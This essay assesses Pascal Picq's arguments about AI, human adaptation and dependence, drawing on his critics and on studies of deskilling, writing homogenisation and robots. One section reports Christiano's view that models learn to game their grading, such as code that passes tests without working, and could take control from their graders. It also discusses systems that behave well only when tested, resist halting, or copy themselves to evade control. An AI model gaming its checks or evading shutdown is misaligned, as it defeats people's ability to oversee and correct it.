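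A profession can lose a skill more permanently than one person can. An experienced doctor who becomes inattentive may recover within weeks, but if trainees never learn to work without AI, there will eventually be nobody left to teach the skill. Regular tests without AI would help to prevent this, and there is some evidence from competitive programming that such tests can identify people who have kept learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming site from 2018 to 2025 and found patterns consistent with AI-free contests admitting people who use AI alongside their practice and excluding those who use it to avoid practising.

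None of this is enough to support Picq's claim about slavery. He told Dassault Systèmes that if machines replace our abilities, "humankind's days will be numbered". But people in cities depend completely on tractors without being enslaved by them. Dependence becomes servitude when somebody can use it to make demands. With AI, that could be the company that owns the system, in a role like that of La Boétie's tyrant, or a system that pursues its own aims. Picq can't mean the system and also hold that the machines pose no threat. If he means the company, his objection is to the owners of AI.

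### Whether the machines themselves are dangerous

When Picq published his book in 2017, no AI system could plan and carry out long tasks on a computer, so he had good reason to look for the danger somewhere other than the systems' own behaviour. Some researchers now see the danger there. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026).

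Developers train models by scoring their work and reinforcing whatever earned a high score. If a model finds a way to score well without doing the job, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise, training reinforces that too. Christiano thinks models are learning to game the grading in this way. He worries that a far more capable system that had come to pursue high scores might get even higher ones by taking control away from the people who grade it.

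That last step is the most speculative, and the three-year date is one expert's judgement. But the argument doesn't depend on human laziness. The developers could be hard-working and have lost none of their skills, and still train such a system, because they see the score but not the reason for it. A decline in people's ability to check a machine's work would make the problem worse, so Picq's warning and Christiano's can both be right.

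A recent incident shows why developers take how AI systems behave seriously. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Picq could fairly point out that people set up the training and stopped it. But the new safeguards restrict what the model can do, and they would be needed however diligent OpenAI's staff were.

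The best reply on Picq's side is that AI systems affect the world only because people build them, deploy them and connect them to things that matter. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) develop a related position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. They therefore call for institutional reform, and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. This improves on Picq's call for individuals to stay mentally active, because it asks institutions to act. A hospital can require a second reader for scans, and a bank can refuse to let an AI agent move money unsupervised, whether or not their employees are lazy.

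The reply does not settle what happens when a system acts against its makers' intentions. An institution can shut down a system it knows is misbehaving, but this is harder if the system behaves well whenever anyone tests it, or can keep running after the order to stop. La Boétie advised people to stop obeying the tyrant, who would then fall because he depended on his subjects. The same advice works against an AI system only while it depends on people to run it, and a system able to copy itself and evade control would no longer do so.

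Picq claims that the threat comes from "how we interact" with machines. In one sense this must be true, since every accident with a machine involves someone who built or used it, but in that sense it explains very little. If a chimpanzee mauls its keeper, someone chose to put them together, and the keeper may have been careless. The chimpanzee's strength and temper are still part of the explanation, and whoever designs the enclosure has to account for them. Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine allow for a machine's own characteristics in *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), a discussion that opens with the historian Melvin Kranzberg's remark that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral.

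Picq similarly complained about researchers who ignored what went on in animals' brains, and he told Dassault Systèmes that whether people accept an AI system "boils down to what's actually going on in the machine". If so, what goes on in the machine is also relevant to whether it is safe.

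## The advice to adapt, and the critics who call it submission

In 2002 Kevin Warwick, the British cybernetics professor whose jibe gave Picq a book title, had electrodes implanted in the nerves of his left forearm. When he closed his hand, a robotic hand 3,400 miles away closed too, according to Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*. That May, the French newspaper *Libération* printed his prediction that people who chose to remain human and refused implants would become a subspecies, the "chimpanzees of the future".

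Warwick's exact words are uncertain. Pièces et main d'œuvre quoted him in 2017 on people who refuse to "implant" themselves, but Pièces et main d'œuvre (2018) has "augment" in the same sentence. The idea is certainly his, though. In 2008 he told Scientific American that those who refused would be "some sort of subspecies", as cows are now. In *Transhumanism*, Warwick (2016) asks whether people with machine-linked brains will regard ordinary humans as humans now regard cows or chimpanzees.

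This is wrong as biology, because subspecies differ in inherited traits and implants are not inherited. Warwick was really predicting a difference in status, in which people without implants would be unable to communicate with the superintelligent machines at the top of society.

Picq changed the prediction when he repeated it in the 2019 interview with Dassault Systèmes. He attributed it to an unnamed pioneer of robotics and made it about people "who refuse to accept AI". They are not the same group as people who refuse brain surgery, who may still use a chatbot. Picq replied that the man didn't understand how intelligent chimpanzees are, but he didn't defend the people who refuse AI.

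Those people had already adopted the name. In *A Call from the Chimpanzees of the Future*, dated November 2014, Pièces et main d'œuvre asked readers to resist transhumanism, and the group published a book-length manifesto under the same name in 2017. In Bordeaux, others calling themselves chimpanzees of the future refused to join a debate at a conference linked to Singularity University, a Californian institution that promotes such technologies. They said in a text that Pièces et main d'œuvre published that taking part would already mean accepting.

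### What apes can teach about machines

Picq's reply to Warwick draws on a longer argument about apes. On page 321 of his 2017 book, he writes that our cultures still refuse to admit the social and political intelligence of great apes, and that for the same foolish reasons they are not preparing to live with artificial intelligences. Great apes do have political intelligence. At a Dutch zoo in the 1970s, the primatologist Frans de Waal watched an ageing male chimpanzee, who could no longer rule alone, help a younger male become leader and share in the privileges.

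Machines don't share our ancestry as apes do, so the argument is stronger as a claim about the people judging them. People who believe only humans can think may misjudge any other intelligence, whatever its origin.

This belief may distort people's views of apes and chatbots in opposite directions. People underrated apes partly because apes don't talk. Chatbots talk fluently, so people who take language as the sign of a mind will tend to overrate them. The philosopher Alombert, in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, objects to words such as "intelligent" and "learning" for software because they attribute human abilities to it. Picq's advice to take other minds more seriously corrects the tendency to underrate apes, but could lead people to overrate chatbots even more.

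He more usefully compares current thinking about AI with behaviourism, which treated the animal's brain as a "black box". He notes that Cédric Villani's report to the French government recommended opening the box. Behaviour alone can mislead, as it did around 1900, when a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse was reading small movements that people made without noticing. Similarly, an AI model may pass an exam because its training data contained the answers.

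Pfungst solved his puzzle with a better test, without looking inside the horse. AI researchers can test a model and also look inside it. They can copy it, alter the copy and read every number in it, which no ethologist could do with a chimpanzee, though reading the numbers is still far from understanding them.

Picq also cites Japan as evidence. He told Dassault Systèmes that differences between French and Japanese ways of thinking explain why the Japanese are more advanced in ethology and accept humanoid robots more readily. His claim about ethology has some support. In the 1950s, Japanese researchers on the island of Koshima named individual monkeys and tracked how the habit of washing sweet potatoes spread from one young female, while many Western scientists thought it unscientific to name animals.

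The claim about robots is weaker. *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2009) compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. The Japanese staff had far more experience of robots, but on tests of unspoken associations, both groups linked pleasant things more with humans and weapons more with robots. The researchers concluded that factors such as economic structure and government policy explain the use of robots better than attitudes do. Staff at two universities can't represent two nations, and the study is old. Still, it doesn't support the idea that respect for animal minds makes people readier for machines, and in any case people can accept a robot without understanding it.

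### Diversity as a stock of variations

Picq argues on page 314 of the 2017 book that people must adapt to the changes AI brings, rather than fear or welcome them. To him, adapting means drawing on "existing variations" and organising them differently.

This is sound biology. Sticklebacks in the sea have bony plates along their sides. When the glaciers of the last ice age melted, some of these fish colonised freshwater lakes, where lighter armour was an advantage. A few of the sea fish already carried an old gene variant for light armour, so selection could spread it in one lake after another without a new mutation. A society with several ways of teaching children or running a clinic likewise has more alternatives when conditions change.

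In *Faut-il suivre Un paléoanthropologue dans l'entreprise ?*, Le Bas (2017), an economist sympathetic to Picq, calls Picq's 2011 business book remarkable but thinks the biology misleads about where variations come from. The book distinguishes "Darwinian" innovation, in which people try things without asking what use they will be, from "Lamarckian" innovation, in which engineers improve an established product in response to demand. Picq thinks French industry is good at the Lamarckian sort and neglects the Darwinian. Le Bas agrees that companies need both, but objects that corporate research isn't random in the way mutation is. Researchers can't be sure which idea will succeed, so they work partly blind, but they become less blind as they learn from earlier successes. Companies also don't have offspring. Picq warns in the book against loose analogies between business and biology, but Le Bas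 thinks he then overuses them.

The objection matters for AI because people who produce variety on purpose can also destroy it. One company can give the same writing assistant to hundreds of millions of people, whereas nobody can decide that every stickleback will have the same armour. Alombert fears that this will lead to uniformity. A language model produces likely sequences of words, so unusual expressions tend to drop out. She expects the effect to grow as machine-written text fills the internet and developers train new models on it. She goes too far in saying that these systems eliminate everything new, since a program can arrange common words into a sentence that nobody has written before. Researchers can test the narrower worry that people who use the same model will write more alike.

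In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own cultures, with and without suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles in what they wrote about and how they wrote it. The suggestions also saved the Americans more time than the Indians. A few short tasks can't show that a culture is losing anything permanently, but Picq's argument should make him fear this kind of loss, because each writer gets some help while the group as a whole becomes less varied.

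### Robots, leisure and an income for everyone

Picq's economic advice in 2017 was to welcome robots. In passages that Pièces et main d'œuvre quote, he writes that France has always preferred exploiting women and other men to trusting robots. He points to Germany, which had more robots and more jobs, and asks whether installing machines isn't better than moving factories abroad.

A country can have many robots and many industrial workers at once, as Germany does, but this doesn't mean the robots created the jobs. A country with successful exporters will have both the money for robots and plenty of work for people. The robots in German car factories also did mostly physical work, while Picq expected machines to do mental work as well.

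For the longer term, Picq takes up a picture from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who wrote *The Second Machine Age*, in which disagreeable physical and intellectual work has disappeared and everyone receives a comfortable minimum income. He asks whether such a society could avoid splitting into an elite and everyone else, as in the science-fiction film *Elysium*, and then endorses work for the robots and *otium* (leisure) for the humans. He thus considers a basic income as part of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's vision. The firmer conclusion, that a world of robots could be good news if governments redistributed the wealth to pay for an income for all, comes from *Le Monde*'s article about the book.

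*Otium* was the Romans' word for free time, at its best spent on study, writing and conversation. This explains how Picq can recommend a life of leisure while warning that inactive people will end up as slaves. But an income only pays for the time, and people would still need schools, clubs and projects to give them reasons to use it well. They would also need some way of keeping the income. Pièces et main d'œuvre predict that those in charge would pay a minimal allowance only while the powerless were numerous enough to cause unrest. That is a pessimistic guess, but people whose work nobody needs couldn't protect their income by threatening to strike.

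Picq also tells readers to learn from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who he says was the first to speak of evolutionary economics, in 1912, and who acknowledged a debt to Darwin late in life. This history is doubtful. According to Le Bas, Schumpeter's first book discusses economic evolution without using biology, and the Darwinian analogy is clearest among early American institutional economists such as Thorstein Veblen. In 1898, Veblen was already asking why economics was not an evolutionary science. This doesn't refute Picq's comparison of inventors and entrepreneurs with variation and selection, but he can't rely on Schumpeter's authority for it.

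### Who is behind the word "evolution"

Pièces et main d'œuvre object mainly that "human evolution" is the wrong name for what is happening. They say that AI comes from the decisions of a particular class of people, including scientists, engineers, managers, entrepreneurs and their financiers. Calling it evolution makes those decisions look natural, so people stop asking who made them and who gains, and "adaptation" becomes a polite word for obedience. The group reads Picq as believing that resistance is useless, because nobody can stop evolution, and wrong, because evolution is leading somewhere better.

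The complaint is older than Picq's book. Alombert quotes the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who argued in 1980 that advertisers had taken over scientific metaphors such as "artificial brain", and that this hid the decision-makers behind the anonymity of the machine.

Sébastien Navarro makes a related objection in a January 2026 review, published in À contretemps, of a book on generative AI by the philosopher Éric Sadin. He mocks Picq's view of history by writing, "From flint to silicon, the line is straight". Picq does say that the mechanisms at work in the age of stone tools are the same today. Navarro gives Picq only a paragraph, but the rest of the review suggests he thinks Picq overlooks AI's roots in industrial capitalism, which in his account has always replaced people's control over their work with the pace of machines.

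Navarro describes a man who looks after the public gardens in his village. The man was happily designing information boards for a future arboretum until his superior told him to drop it, because AI would do it faster and better. The gardener adapted, in the sense that he had to do something else, but he had no part in the decision, whereas the man who made a flint tool decided what to make and kept the skill.

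Pièces et main d'œuvre also find Picq's choice of apes as models awkward. His book opens with the prediction that the great apes will be gone by 2050, yet he presents them as animals that have found excellent ways of adapting. The date looks too early, since well over 100,000 chimpanzees still live in the wild. But apes are disappearing despite being well adapted to forests, largely because people cut the forests down and hunt them. Picq's advice has the same difficulty, because a workforce can also adapt superbly and still lose everything when somebody else controls its surroundings.

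The critics are less convincing when they reject the technology altogether. Pièces et main d'œuvre argue that public ownership would change nothing, because complex machinery always needs specialists and a hierarchy, and nobody can run the internet or the railways through a general assembly. They are right that a general assembly can't run the railways, but a parliament can still set safety rules for them. Calling a change "evolution" also need not excuse the people responsible for it, since people still blame breeders for the flat faces that selection gave pugs.

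### Whether adapting can mean refusing

Picq has a partial answer to the charge of preaching obedience. In the 2017 book he writes that humans are "more than ever" the actors in these upheavals, though they are not always aware of it and feel little responsibility towards future generations. In a warm review of the book, Revue Politique et Parlementaire quotes his complaint that everything is changing without any vision of progress. The description of his Nantes lecture uses the critics' word when Picq asks what becomes of the brain under its "submissions" to networks and attention algorithms. He would have no reason to ask this if he believed that people should simply go along with the machines.

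But saying that "we humans" are the actors doesn't specify which humans. The gardener and his superior are both human, but only one of them decided. Picq also writes, on page 308, that human societies hate change, and he uses this to explain why people distrust researchers and entrepreneurs. The critics are right about him here, because he treats this distrust as a matter of temperament when it may rest on a good argument.

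A society can adapt by refusing a technology, if adaptation has the meaning it has in Picq's social writing. There it means a deliberate change of habits or institutions, which can include passing a law, whereas a moth can't refuse soot. Le Bas reads the business book as being about companies that adapt to their surroundings and also help to create them. A country that bans face recognition in its streets, or makes hospitals keep a doctor in charge of diagnosis, changes the surroundings in which companies develop AI.

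Picq supplies a test for such laws. One of the lessons he draws from Darwin is that what people do today limits the ability of future generations to build "their own idea of progress". By this standard, the choices that deserve most suspicion are the ones that are hardest to undo. Ending the training of translators, for example, deserves more suspicion than adopting an office chatbot, because a country may need a generation to get its translators back. Picq's principle can therefore justify refusing some technologies, but when he tells people to adapt, he nearly always means in practice that they should adopt the technology, and in the passages that Pièces et main d'œuvre quote, he never names one that they should refuse.

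Some people do refuse and manage well. The Old Order Amish in the United States consider technologies one at a time, and many keep a telephone in a shed outside so that it doesn't interrupt family life. Their numbers double roughly every twenty years, so they are doing very well even by the biologist's measure of leaving descendants. But they are a minority living among people who haven't refused, and whose hospitals they use, so their success doesn't show that everyone could refuse.

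Most people who refuse a technology on their own end up at a disadvantage. Warwick's threat works only if many others accept implants, just as a translator who won't use AI loses clients only because other translators will. A common rule removes that disadvantage, as a ban on doping protects athletes who don't want the drugs. The rule applies only where the law does, though, and countries also compete with one another. Still, people who want to do without AI probably have more to gain from regulation than from personal resolve, and Picq says less about regulation than about any other part of adaptation.

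His case for diversity gives him a further reason to protect them. If nobody knows how heavy reliance on AI will turn out, a society should want some schools, clinics and newspapers to work without it, so that others have something to compare themselves with and, if necessary, go back to. That would make the chimpanzees of the future part of the stock of variations. Pièces et main d'œuvre, which calls on readers to "Destroy machines", would be unlikely to welcome that role.
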